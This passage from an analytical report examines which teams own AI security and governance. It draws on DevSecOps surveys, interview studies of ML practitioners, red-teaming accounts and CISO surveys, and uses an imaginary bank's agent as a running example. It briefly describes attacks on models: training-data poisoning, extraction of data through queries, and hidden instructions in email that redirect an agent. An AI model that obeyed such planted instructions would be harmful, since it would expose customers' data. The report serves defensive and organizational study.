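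But Puppet compared different companies at one moment and did not follow any of them from level 1 to level 5. Companies that gave up because the middle levels were too hard would not appear at level 5, so the survey can't show that persisting leads to better results. Puppet also placed 79% of companies in the middle stages of DevOps overall, the same share as the year before. Only about 9% of respondents worked in security teams, an average of around 50 per level, so the figures for security staff are based on few people.

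Most of the benefits Puppet reports are respondents' opinions. At level 5, 82% thought their security practices significantly improved their company's security, compared with 38% where security was not integrated. Agreement that security was a shared responsibility also rose with integration, from 58% to 89%. On a more objective measure, how quickly companies fixed vulnerabilities, Puppet was surprised to find no dramatic improvement, though its *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) links full integration to quicker fixing of critical ones.

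At level 3, 47% of companies said audits often or always found problems that needed immediate correction, compared with 27% at level 1 and 29% at level 5. Puppet suspects that companies at level 1 find little because they hardly look, and that companies at level 5 have already fixed the obvious problems. Similarly, a bank with few recorded chatbot failures could be hardly looking for them, or it could have already fixed the obvious ones.

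Security staff have continued to complain that developers don't do their share. GitLab, which sells DevSecOps tools, surveyed over 4,000 software professionals in 2019, and 49% of the security staff said they struggled to get developers to prioritize fixing vulnerabilities, according to Slashdot's *Is There Tension Between Developers and Security Professionals?*

For *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Assal and Chiasson (2018) interviewed 13 developers about 15 teams, each at a different company in North America. Six teams considered security at most stages of their work, and the other nine considered it barely or not at all. On some of those nine teams, developers faced no consequences for introducing a security flaw, although an ordinary bug would count against them. One developer had taken a security course but didn't use it at work because security wasn't a priority there.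 Another asked managers about security, and they said the company wasn't focusing on it at the moment.

The study had only 13 volunteers, one from each team, so it can't show how common this is, but it does give a plausible reason why training and tools so often disappoint. University of South Florida researchers worked inside software companies for *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company*. They also found managers who often valued developers' productivity above their ability to build secure software.

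Critics of DevSecOps can point to these cases. A company can announce that security is everyone's job, move the work from specialists to developers, and leave the developers with the same deadlines and no power to delay a release. Their position then resembles the one Erwin complained about for CISOs, except that the people left with the responsibility are more junior.

Security champions are especially exposed to this. Some of the teams Assal and Chiasson studied relied on one knowledgeable person in much the same way, though the study did not cover champion programs. On one team, a single developer with a security background tested every feature that colleagues had marked as sensitive. Those colleagues had no security background, so they could easily miss a sensitive feature. On another team, the people who understood security became "overloaded" with reviews on top of their normal work.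 A champion with hours set aside for security might do much better.

The teams that took security seriously had tools or procedures to enforce it, as well as goodwill. One used a tool that blocked code from compiling if it broke certain rules. On another, developers could dispute the security testers' findings but had to justify dismissing them. Outside pressure also worked, at least on one team that tested for security only because auditors were coming. Company size mattered less than one might expect, since the smallest company's team was among the careful ones.

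*Software security in practice* (Assal, Morkonda and colleagues, 2025) describes secure development as a continuing challenge for developers, despite the guidance and tools available to them.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about authority seems to apply best to AI. Microsoft's experts made more progress once someone senior decided that features could wait, and the careful teams in Assal and Chiasson's interviews had rules that hurried developers could not skip. A bank that appoints an AI specialist to each product team without giving them time, or any power over the launch, should expect the same disappointment as companies with overloaded security experts.

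The SDL's advice on timing also suits AI. Someone who joins while the product team is choosing the agent's tools can ask what the agent might promise a customer as well as what an attacker might steal. The SDL was built only for the second question. Even the extension to machine learning that Siva Kumar and colleagues called for in 2020 concerned deliberate attacks, so a bank that copied it would still have no one responsible for the invented refund policy.

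The SDL's way of learning from mistakes works less well for models. When Microsoft understood a coding error, it could add a rule to its scanners and search its other programs for the same error. A model's wrong answer doesn't come from a faulty line of code that a scanner could find. The bank can add the refund question to its tests, but a model that passes may still answer wrongly when a customer words the question differently.

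Automated checks need adjusting too. A scanner returns the same result each time it runs on the same code, but an agent's answers vary, so the bank would have to run each test many times and agree on a pass rate before a launch is due.

The bank also has less control over the product than Microsoft had. Microsoft could halt work on Windows because it owned the product, but the bank can delay only its own launch, not the supplier's updates. Checks that run when the bank's developers submit a change will not run when the supplier updates the model. The bank would need a contract that fixes the model's version or requires the supplier to give notice of updates, and a team responsible for repeating the tests after each update.

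## Interviews with engineers, security staff and product teams

When a bank rents a model, someone needs to repeat the bank's tests each time the supplier changes it. Since about 2020, researchers have interviewed people who build and protect AI systems about whether anyone at their companies has duties like this. Interviews can help explain why a job goes undone, because people can describe what they assumed and whom they relied on. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, since most samples are small and the participants volunteered.

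The earlier studies mostly concern adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks through a model's inputs or training data and the defenses against them. Participants typically trained models to classify images, forecast sales or recommend products. They weren't running agents that send email, so their accounts describe how companies worked then, not how they work today.

### Early studies of attacks on models

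Siva Kumar and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who wanted to extend the SDL to machine learning, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organizations. At some organizations, one person did both jobs. None of the organizations were startups, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. Twenty-two worked in fields where security matters a lot, such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity.

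All 28 organizations considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Those priorities were reasonable in 2020 but are harder to defend now that a stranger can give instructions to an agent by email.

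The paper says in one place that 25 of 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their models, and in another that 22 of 25 did. Three government organizations gave no satisfactory answer, and the first figure probably counts them as lacking the tools. The smaller count is safer to cite, although both are nearly nine in ten.

Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted these attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect this assumption came from experience with ordinary software, where analysts expect Google or Facebook to test a library heavily before releasing it. But a library only supplies the code for training a model, and even flawless code can produce a model that an attacker can fool, because the weakness comes from what the model learned from its data. Ten of the organizations rented models as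 a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to make them robust.

Security analysts also couldn't see what the models were doing. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers log important events in their machine learning systems and send the logs to the security team's monitoring software. They also suggest dividing risk assessment, with developers working out how much damage an attack could do and an independent security team attempting one to see how likely it is to succeed. At the imaginary bank, the ML team would list what the agent could do with customer records if an attacker tricked it, and the security team would try to trick it.

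Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed both developers and security staff, so they could have reported how often the two people at the same organization each thought the other was responsible. They pooled the answers, so the study provides little evidence about the dispute.

In a 2020 online survey for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) asked ML practitioners more directly who took care of the security of the models where they worked. Usually it was the participant, a group or a designated expert, but some participants at both large and small companies answered "nobody". In the comments, people named the IT department, the security team, the data scientists, or whoever put the model into service. One relied on Google's and Amazon's cloud services and hoped that their default protection was enough.

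The 83 participants were unpaid volunteers who knew that the survey was about security and privacy, so they probably cared about the subject more than most of their colleagues. Even so, 24% had heard of none of the four attacks in the questionnaire. About 65% called securing models important or very important, but they were hardly more aware of the threats and defenses than the other participants.

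Some of the "nobody" answers may be wrong. Most participants had one to three years of experience with machine learning, and a junior data scientist may not know that a security team checks the models. That would still be a problem, because someone who doesn't know whom to call will be slow to report anything odd.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Participants drew how data moved through their system and marked where an attacker might strike. Four assigned responsibility for attacks on models to others, such as a client or other teams. Seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability, and nine believed that something they already had in place would work as a defense.

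For ordinary security, participants assumed that someone would try to steal a password, and they deliberately used encryption and access controls. Some of their defenses against attacks on models, by contrast, existed by accident. Three participants had people review their systems' behavior, but for reasons other than stopping attackers. If nobody has recorded that such a review also protects the model, a product manager can drop it to save money, and the security team will have no reason to object.

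In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that 24 (17%) had encountered a circumvention of their organization's AI systems. Grosse and colleagues classed only five of the 24 cases as attacks on a model. Six practitioners reported data breaches, four reported conventional attacks such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

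In one of the five attacks, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. A security team watching the network wouldn't see this, and an ML team could easily mistake it for careless labeling.

Two more of the five came from self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. Such uncertainty makes it hard to give attacks to the security team and mistakes to the ML team, because a company must first know which it is facing. When the bank's agent mails out the wrong customer's file, nobody can tell at first whether hidden text caused it. The bank would do better to choose who responds based on the damage, and let that team find the cause.

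Grosse and colleagues also found that practitioners who had encountered circumventions reported more protective measures at their organizations. Companies may add measures after an incident, but those with more measures may also notice more incidents.

### Isolation and undefined responsibility

The fullest account of why ML teams leave this work undone is *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, by Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023). They interviewed 21 ML practitioners, mostly data scientists and data engineers, for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $89 per interview. The advertisement didn't mention security, to avoid favoring people already interested in it. Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defense in place.

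Several participants had no contact with their company's security staff. One, a data scientist and manager working on banking models, had never done a project with the security team and described the two groups as living in "two different sets of worlds". This person was not very worried about attacks on models because they saw the security team as the first line of defense. Mink and colleagues think this confidence was misplaced because clients could query the models. A dishonest client might extract confidential data from the answers without breaking into anything, and conventional security measures don't prevent that.

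ML staff were often isolated from one another too. Some data scientists didn't know how colleagues had collected or protected the data, and one data engineer knew little about the models the data would train. This separation makes it harder to stop poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. The bad examples arrive while one team is collecting data, the defense may belong in another team's training code, and the harm appears only once customers use the product. Several participants still considered their data safe because it came from inside the company or from a client.

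When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for security, some participants could not name anyone. One said that at the companies where they had worked, "nobody cares about this". Only one participant reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. Others were sure that the job was someone else's, and named a security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the company's owner, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which everyone contributes a little to the harm, because these participants thought they had no part in it.

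A few people acted without being asked. One removed private information from a dataset because it seemed the right thing to do. That probably protected somebody, but the company can't rely on employees volunteering, and it may not notice that this work has stopped when that employee leaves.

Participants generally favored defending models, but several expected other goals to take priority. Projects were too short to leave time for it. One participant, who worked in defense intelligence, thought a company would need three or four very expensive specialists. Some defenses also make a model less accurate. One participant argued that a bank would not accept this because inaccurate predictions cost it money, so security staff rather than modelers should adapt. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project.

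Neither is obviously wrong, because the answer depends on how much the defense costs and how much it saves. Suppose a defense makes a fraud model slightly less accurate, which costs the bank an extra $200,000 a year in fraud, and a successful attack would cost $1 million. The defense is worth having if it prevents more than one such attack every five years on average. The ML team can estimate the cost of the lost accuracy, but the security team is better placed to guess how often attackers would succeed, so if the teams never speak, the ML team will consider only the $200,000 loss.

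Many participants tested their models for accuracy and strange inputs, but not for attacks. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. None monitored a live model for attacks. Their willingness to test suggests that some teams would also look for attacks if they had a method and the time.

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies clearly assign responsibility for these risks, appoint security champions within ML teams, and set aside time for security checks. They also warn that when a company designates an expert, everyone else may stop worrying about the problem.

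### Did recruiting freelancers exaggerate the isolation?

A freelancer on a three-month contract may never meet the company's security team or read its policies, and is often hired for one narrow task. If most of the 21 participants were describing jobs like that, Mink and colleagues could have found isolation from security teams even at companies where permanent staff work closely with them. They acknowledge that practitioners on Upwork may not represent the profession, and they don't generalize from the sample.

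Many participants seem to have known companies from the inside. All had developed models, or gathered data for them, in a company setting. Some had taken the company's standard security training, attended conferences at its expense, or were familiar with its lunchtime talks. These sound more like the experiences of employees than of short-term contractors. Lunchtime talks are an easy way for a security team to meet data scientists, but no participant reported security staff taking part in such events.

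Researchers who recruited in other ways found similar gaps. Siva Kumar and colleagues chose organizations and spoke to the people in charge, Bieringer and colleagues recruited from startups, and Boenisch and colleagues advertised on social media. Recruiting freelancers probably made the isolation look more complete than it usually is, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Companies also hire freelancers to build models, and if those freelancers don't know who is responsible for securing their work, the companies have a gap even when their permanent staff cooperate well.

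A more important limitation may be that Mink and colleagues heard only from the ML side. If a data scientist calls the security team isolated, that team might reply that it offers to review every model but the data scientists ignore its emails.

### Product teams and responsible-AI staff

The invented refund policy involves no attacker, so the interviews about adversarial machine learning barely cover it. Preventing it depends on the product and ML teams agreeing on what the agent should do. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of cooperation, based on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organizations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. Teams had particular trouble deciding what the model had to do, agreeing on the quality and amount of training data, and fitting the finished model into the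 product.

One organization's product team hired four data scientists at another company to build a model for quality control in a production process, and dealt with them formally and at a distance. At another organization, eight people worked as one team to build a health product for a government client, but the only data scientist still felt somewhat isolated. The team heard from the client only when something went wrong. Seating everyone together will probably help less than some companies hope.

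Software teams usually divide work by splitting a program into parts and agreeing on how the parts will connect. Each team can then ignore what happens inside the others' parts, but a task that involves more than one part can end up with no one responsible for it. Suppose the bank's product team asks for a model that answers at least 98% of refund questions correctly, and the ML team delivers one as agreed. The product team may assume that the ML team has also arranged for something to catch the wrong answers. Nahar and colleagues recommend writing down the responsibilities as well as the technical details of each connection, which might expose the misunderstanding before launch.

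Ten of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed commented on a draft of the findings, and all ten broadly agreed with it. But they interviewed few managers and no clients, and at several organizations they interviewed only one person.

More recent work suggests that unclear responsibility is still a problem. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, interviewed 12 practitioners at one global semiconductor company and identified 16 recurring difficulties. Unclear roles and responsibilities were the most critical. Even a large, technically sophisticated company can therefore have this problem, but the study can't establish how common it is elsewhere, because it covers only one company with unusual constraints, including products that can take months to make and strict rules about data.

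People who agree to look after quality may mean different things by it. Azamnouri and colleagues describe research by Almahmoud and colleagues (2021) at a large technology company, where technical staff often judged a model by measures such as accuracy, while product managers and designers considered usability and trust. At the bank, an ML team could report excellent quality in the same week that the product team receives complaints about false promises.

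Azamnouri and colleagues also describe a possible remedy from Wu (2024), who interviewed 11 professionals about the V-model, a systems engineering method that pairs each design stage with a matching test. If the bank used it, the product team would also have to specify a test when it wrote that the agent must never invent a refund policy. That would be a natural time to decide who runs the test.

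Staff who work on fairness and ethics have the added difficulty of often needing help from teams that don't report to them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which reviews earlier research on these staff, cites Deng and colleagues' finding that people who evaluate fairness often have to do "bridging work" between colleagues who understand the problem differently. It also cites Widder and colleagues, who found that companies treat AI ethics as a low-status chore and often give it to women or other underrepresented employees. Employees with such low status are unlikely to win an argument with a product director about a launch date.

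Deng and colleagues also found a more promising approach, which is to add fairness questions to existing requirements such as privacy assessments. If the bank's privacy review already has an owner and must finish before launch, adding ten refund questions to it would give the test an owner and a deadline. The privacy staff would need help judging the answers, but the launch could not go ahead until someone had asked the questions.

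### Testers of generative AI

Some companies that build generative AI now have staff who try to make it fail, a practice called red teaming. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, including testers inside technology companies, testers at outside firms, engineers who did it alongside other work, and university researchers. The company testers had a clear assignment, which many of Mink and colleagues' participants lacked, but several had little power to make anyone act on their findings.

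Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before public release. Software companies spent years trying to move away from such late testing in ordinary security.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tested weather prediction software, got into its systems and paused its sensors. The red team also made the software produce entertaining false disaster reports. The leaders at first thought the reports could promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the testers to stop. The testers had found a weakness in the basic design, and the defenders had no means of fixing it.

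Both of these testers came under pressure even though they worked for outside firms, which should have made them more independent than employees. A likely reason is that a testing firm wants the client to hire it again. A bank could reduce the pressure by having outside testers report to someone other than the executive whose launch they might delay.

For testers inside companies, the problem may be familiarity with the model. One researcher thought that testers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training method, and become less creative. This is limited evidence for Thompson's view that there is a trade-off between knowledge and independence.

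The testers were also junior and often outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Some interviewees had such narrow assignments that they could do the work perfectly and still miss most failures. At a social media company, each member of a team watched for a fixed set of keywords in AI-written comments. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. An invented refund policy contains no forbidden words, so it would pass this kind of test. An engineer at an online shopping company said that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry.

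The testers who gave these accounts were 26 years old on average, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Ren and colleagues recruited them through social networks and referrals, and did not interview the bosses they described, who might have had reasons that a junior tester didn't see. Chinese rules on online content also encourage keyword lists, so testers in other countries may have different complaints. The study is therefore better evidence that naming a tester can fail than of how often it fails.

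Security staff who use AI face the question of responsibility as customers. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff at security operations centers, which watch a company's systems for intruders. Some were considering language models for this work, and a majority worried about how people would oversee the models. One participant asked who would be responsible if a model made a mistake, and whether it would be the vendor. The same person doubted that a customer hit by ransomware would care how advanced the technology was. European participants also disagreed about the law, with one thinking no regulations applied and another thinking the regulations would block such tools altogether. A bank's security team may therefore be uncertain about its own AI tools while other departments expect it to take responsibility for theirs.

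### Is the problem mainly ignorance?

Training is the obvious remedy if ML staff neglect attacks mainly because they have never heard of them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in two small studies, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. The first surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. Those with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference.

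This fits the idea of two separate professions, but the evidence is very weak. With only 12 participants, one or two different answers could reverse the result. One test for a security background barely reached the usual significance threshold, and one for a machine learning background barely missed it. About two-thirds of the participants thought that security measures could affect a model's accuracy, and Mink and colleagues heard about the same trade-off.

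For the second study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University attempted two hacking puzzles. One required them to corrupt the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would misunderstand orders for a particular cookie. Afterwards, more students agreed that machine learning and security were connected. Kakkad and colleagues questioned them immediately before and after the puzzles, so nobody knows whether the effect would last. The students had also volunteered as security enthusiasts, and it is unknown whether the effect would occur among data scientists with no interest in security.

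Training would probably help the participants in the earlier studies who thought that a library or a password protected their models. It would do less for those who understood the danger but had no time to deal with it, and almost nothing for a tester whose boss wants the defenders to win. Lack of authority needs a different remedy from ignorance, and a company can easily buy a training course without changing its launch process.

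People in several of these studies also relied on others without checking their work. Security analysts trusted the makers of libraries, data scientists trusted the security team or a cloud provider, and startups trusted their clients. Researchers recruited these samples in quite different ways, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one unusual group of participants. A survey in which each team says "someone handles that" would therefore make a company look safer than it is.

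### Whose accounts are missing

Most of the evidence comes from people who build models. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed security staff about attacks on models, but that was around 2020. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* includes security staff, but they discussed AI as a tool for their own work. The studies include even fewer product managers. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people, only three of them product owners, and Ren and colleagues interviewed one product manager with red teaming duties. None of these studies focuses on governance offices, which many companies have created since the earlier interviews, or on the suppliers that many participants trusted.

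The largest companies are also harder to reach. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, and both refused after internal risk assessments. Some of the least interested people excluded themselves. Nine declined to take part after seeing Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or that the subject wasn't relevant to them. The overall picture could look too bleak if the missing companies are better organized than the rest, but the absence of these individuals probably makes it look too good.

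None of these researchers interviewed everyone involved in the same failure. To learn how responsibility gets lost, a researcher would have to interview the product manager, data scientist, security analyst and governance officer separately, before they had agreed on a shared account. A company could do a small version of this without waiting for an incident by asking each team who must retest the agent after the supplier's next update and comparing the answers.

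## Surveys of who is accountable

Surveys can cover hundreds of companies, but they usually record one person's answer for each, so they can't show whether that person's colleagues would agree. The reported share of companies where security is responsible for AI ranges from 7% to 53% across surveys, mostly because the researchers asked different questions of different people.

In October 2026, IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives, published a survey asking 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) which executive had primary accountability for AI governance. According to Hinton, it was the CISO at 26% of companies with revenues under $1 billion, 11% of those with $1 billion to $10 billion, and 7% of larger ones. At 38% of the midsize companies, it was the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's IT. Between 15% and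 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, answered that no single executive was accountable. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the bottom of that range as 14%.

Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals about a narrower subject, who was primarily accountable for AI security decisions. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, reports that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable at fewer than half of the organizations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organization hadn't decided.

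Security teams take the lead in protecting AI at 53% of organizations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), which announced the results of a survey for Google. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* describes dedicated AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups all having a part in decisions about putting AI into use. Many of these security teams must therefore be protecting systems that other people chose to launch.

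Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* has a much lower figure from about the same time. The CISO or security organization came fourth, with 14.5%, behind the CIO or IT organization (29%), the chief data officer (17.4%) and the infrastructure team (15%). Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report* credits the same figures to Acuvity, an AI security company.

In the table, quotation marks show a survey's own wording.

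| Survey | Subject of the question | Who answered | Who paid or published | Date | Security's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, reported by Hinton | Executive with primary accountability for AI governance | 514 CISOs | A security adviser and an executive recruiter | Published October 2026 | 26%, 11% and 7% at small, midsize and large companies |
| AI Security Decisions Report, reported by Zeltser | Who is primarily accountable for AI security decisions | Over 300 security professionals | Zeltser and Yu | Published September 2026 | Fewer than half |
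| Cloud Security Alliance and Google Cloud | Which team leads in protecting AI | 300 IT and security professionals | Google paid and helped write the questions | Summer 2025 | 53% |
| Acuvity, reissued by Proofpoint | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" (one answer only) | Over 275 senior US staff in security, IT, risk and compliance | A seller of AI security products | August and September 2025 | 14.5% |

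### Why the answers differ

The gap between 53% and 14.5% is too large to be due to chance. In a random sample of about 300 people, sampling error would rarely move a share by more than six percentage points in either direction.

The wording matters more because AI governance covers much more than attacks. The imaginary bank's CISO could correctly tell IANS that the chief AI officer is accountable for AI governance and tell Zeltser that the CISO is accountable for AI security. The CISO would then be accountable for the stolen customer records, and the chief AI officer for the invented refund policy.

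Taking the lead in protecting AI is also different from having primary responsibility for it. A security team might do most of the work of protecting an agent while the CIO answers to the board for it. Acuvity's respondents had to choose one answer from a list that included both the CIO's organization and the CISO's. At a company where the CISO reports to the CIO, either answer would be reasonable.

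Survey results depend on the form of the question. The security company Aikido asked who "would ultimately be held accountable" if a flaw in AI-written code caused a security incident, and 53% chose the security team, which matches the Cloud Security Alliance's figure by coincidence. Respondents could select as many answers as they liked, so many of that 53% may have blamed the developers too.

The respondents' own jobs probably also influenced the results. Acuvity surveyed CIOs, CISOs and chief data officers, and some of them presumably named themselves. Proofpoint doesn't give the mix of job titles, so the CIO's first place could partly reflect how many CIOs took part. IANS used only CISOs' answers, and it's hard to guess which way that biased the result, because a CISO might claim AI governance to gain a bigger role or disown it to avoid blame.

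A survey of CISOs also leaves out companies that don't have one. Deloitte found that 49% of the organizations it surveyed had a CISO in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. If only half of small companies have a CISO, the 26% that IANS found would be only 13% of all small companies.

Survey answers differ by seniority even when the question is worded the same way. In a survey by the security training organization SANS (2026), half of leaders believed their organization had a formal program for AI risk, and practitioners disagreed. The leaders may know about a policy that never reached the staff, or they may be describing a plan as if it already existed. Either way, when a CISO says that somebody owns AI governance, the engineers may not know who it is.

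The surveys agree more closely on how many companies have no single owner. The share is about a quarter in Zeltser's results, counting both shared and undecided accountability, and 15% to 19% in the IANS results. Acuvity found only 10.1%, but its published answers include "shared responsibility" and nothing for "nobody" or "not decided", so a respondent whose company had never discussed the matter would have had to pick something else.

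### How much could be chance

Only 73 of the 514 CISOs worked at companies with revenues of $10 billion or more. At those companies, the most common owner of AI governance was a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%, or about 16 companies), followed by the CIO (18%, or about 13). If the two roles were equally common owners among all large companies, 29 answers would still split 16 to 13 or more unevenly about 71% of the time. The survey therefore doesn't establish that chief AI officers have overtaken CIOs.

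The fall in the CISO's share from 26% to 7% is a different case. It compares about 65 of 249 small companies with 5 of 73 large ones. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 249 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 73) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 percentage points.

The gap between small and large companies is 19 points, and the true gap is probably between 11 and 27 points (95% confidence interval). If small and large companies did not differ, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

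Most of that fall happens between small and midsize companies. The further drop from 11% to 7% could be due to chance. The CISO's lead over the CIO at small companies, 26% against 20%, could be too, since a fair coin would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. The survey gives good evidence that CISOs own AI governance more often at small companies than at larger ones, and that CIOs lead at midsize companies, but it doesn't establish who leads at small or large ones.

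These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample, which they almost certainly weren't. CISOs who answer surveys from a security adviser may care more about AI governance than other CISOs do, and a larger sample of the same kind of people wouldn't fix that.

Acuvity's ranking is even weaker. Third place (15%) and fourth place (14.5%) differ by about one person out of 275. The CIO's lead is solid, but the order of the next few places could easily change in another survey.

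Proofpoint also presents some of its other results inconsistently. A headline figure says 39% "lack any form of AI governance", but the chart shows that only 3% have none and the other 36% have ad hoc practices or a defined framework. A question about likely incidents is labeled "select one only", although the answers add up to about 300%. The answers to the ownership question add up to 98%, so that question probably did allow only one answer.

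### The head of AI security

Hinton reports that 65% of the largest companies in the IANS survey had assigned a head of AI security. This was a dedicated role at 18% of the largest companies, while a leader combined it with another job at 47%.

Coker's figure of 6% for companies under $1 billion overstates the gap with large companies because it counts only dedicated roles. Another 38% of small companies combined the role with another job, so the fair comparison is 65% of large companies with 44% of small ones.

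Respondents mentioned this new role more often than any other. On that basis, the researchers call it one of the fastest-emerging in their data, and Coker's headline describes a surge. But the researchers asked the AI questions for the first time this year, so they have no earlier figure for comparison. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, advises companies to consider whether they can develop the expertise internally before turning to "an increasingly competitive external market". The advice is sensible, though Artico earns its money in that market.

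Appointing a head of AI security doesn't settle who is responsible for how AI behaves. CISOs have primary accountability for AI governance at only 7% of the largest companies, so most heads of AI security there must work alongside another executive who governs AI. At the bank, the head of AI security would naturally be responsible for defending against hidden instructions in emails. The agent's answers about the refund policy could still go untested, particularly if the head of AI security and the chief AI officer each assumed the other was testing its ordinary answers.

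Few boards have a committee that could settle such a disagreement. Among the largest companies, 21% had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, compared with 9% of smaller ones, and between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. BSI, the British standards body, concludes that a person's job title matters less than whether they have enough power, resources and reach across the company.

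### Do companies without an owner have fewer controls?

Some of Zeltser's results suggest that leaving accountability undecided does practical harm. Respondents whose organizations hadn't settled who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. A dedicated control is one a company sets up for a particular asset, such as an agent's credentials. Zeltser takes this as a sign that many of these organizations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI.

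The undecided group was small, probably about 40 people. Zeltser gives the ratio but not the two rates, and the strength of the evidence depends on those rates. A difference between 10% and 20% would amount to about four people and could plausibly be chance, but a difference between 25% and 50% probably would not be.

Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that naming an owner leads to better controls, because experience with AI could explain both. Suppose 100 companies have used AI for years and 100 have just started. Among the experienced companies, 80% have an owner and 80% have controls. Among the new ones, both figures are 20%. Even if having an owner makes no difference within either group, 68% of all companies with an owner would have controls, compared with 32% of those without one.

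| | Companies with an owner | Companies without an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced companies | 80, of which 16 lack controls | 20, of which 4 lack controls |
| Newcomers | 20, of which 16 lack controls | 80, of which 64 lack controls |
| Total | 100, of which 32 lack controls | 100, of which 68 lack controls |

In that case, companies without an owner are about twice as likely to lack controls, as in Zeltser's results, but the whole difference comes from experience with AI and owners have no effect. Company size or a strict regulator could produce the same difference.

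Adopting controls might also lead a company to name an owner, because someone has to run a security tool once the company buys it. Junior respondents may not know about either the owner or the controls.

Organizations without dedicated AI controls may still have defenses, because respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. The imaginary bank, for example, might not count its access rule for customer records as an AI control. Zeltser found that dedicated controls were least common for the assets agents depend on: their credentials, the software connecting models to tools, and working data such as prompts, retrieved content and memory. Respondents most often named credentials and working data as their worries, which makes the lack of dedicated controls there harder to dismiss.

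*AI Security Governance* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) makes a stronger causal claim from similar evidence, though it covers written policies rather than named owners. Of organizations with comprehensive policies, 65% were training staff on AI tools, compared with 27% of those with partial policies and 14% of those still writing them. Confidence in protecting AI systems followed the same order, at 48%, 23% and 16%. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that governance "drives" training and acts as a "maturity multiplier".

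Those words are stronger than the data support. A rich company can afford both policies and training, and people who have just written a comprehensive policy may feel confident whether or not it works. The survey's sponsors also stand to gain from the conclusion, since the Cloud Security Alliance recommends its own governance framework and Google's.

A different IANS survey shows that companies can have an AI policy without testing their AI systems. According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, 66% of 113 CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of the CISOs must have had a policy and no tests, which left their companies with little of the evidence that assurance requires.

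CISOs in that survey who were pessimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months reported less clear ownership of governance, less control over budgets and weaker staffing. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* rightly warns that these are perceptions and associations, which can't show that unclear ownership causes lower confidence or greater risk. In IT Brief New Zealand, IANS's research director, Nick Kakolowski, goes further by listing clear accountability among the sources of long-term confidence. He may well be right, but a confident CISO could still be wrong about how safe the company is.

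A better study would follow the same companies for several years and check whether they added controls after naming an owner for AI behavior. It would also count failures that customers noticed, because a company can have many controls and still let its AI agent promise refunds the company doesn't offer.

### What "internal conflict" means

In HiddenLayer's (2026) survey of 250 IT and security leaders, 73% reported "internal conflict over ownership of AI security controls". If "conflict" here means serious fights, most companies have a much worse problem than the other surveys suggest.

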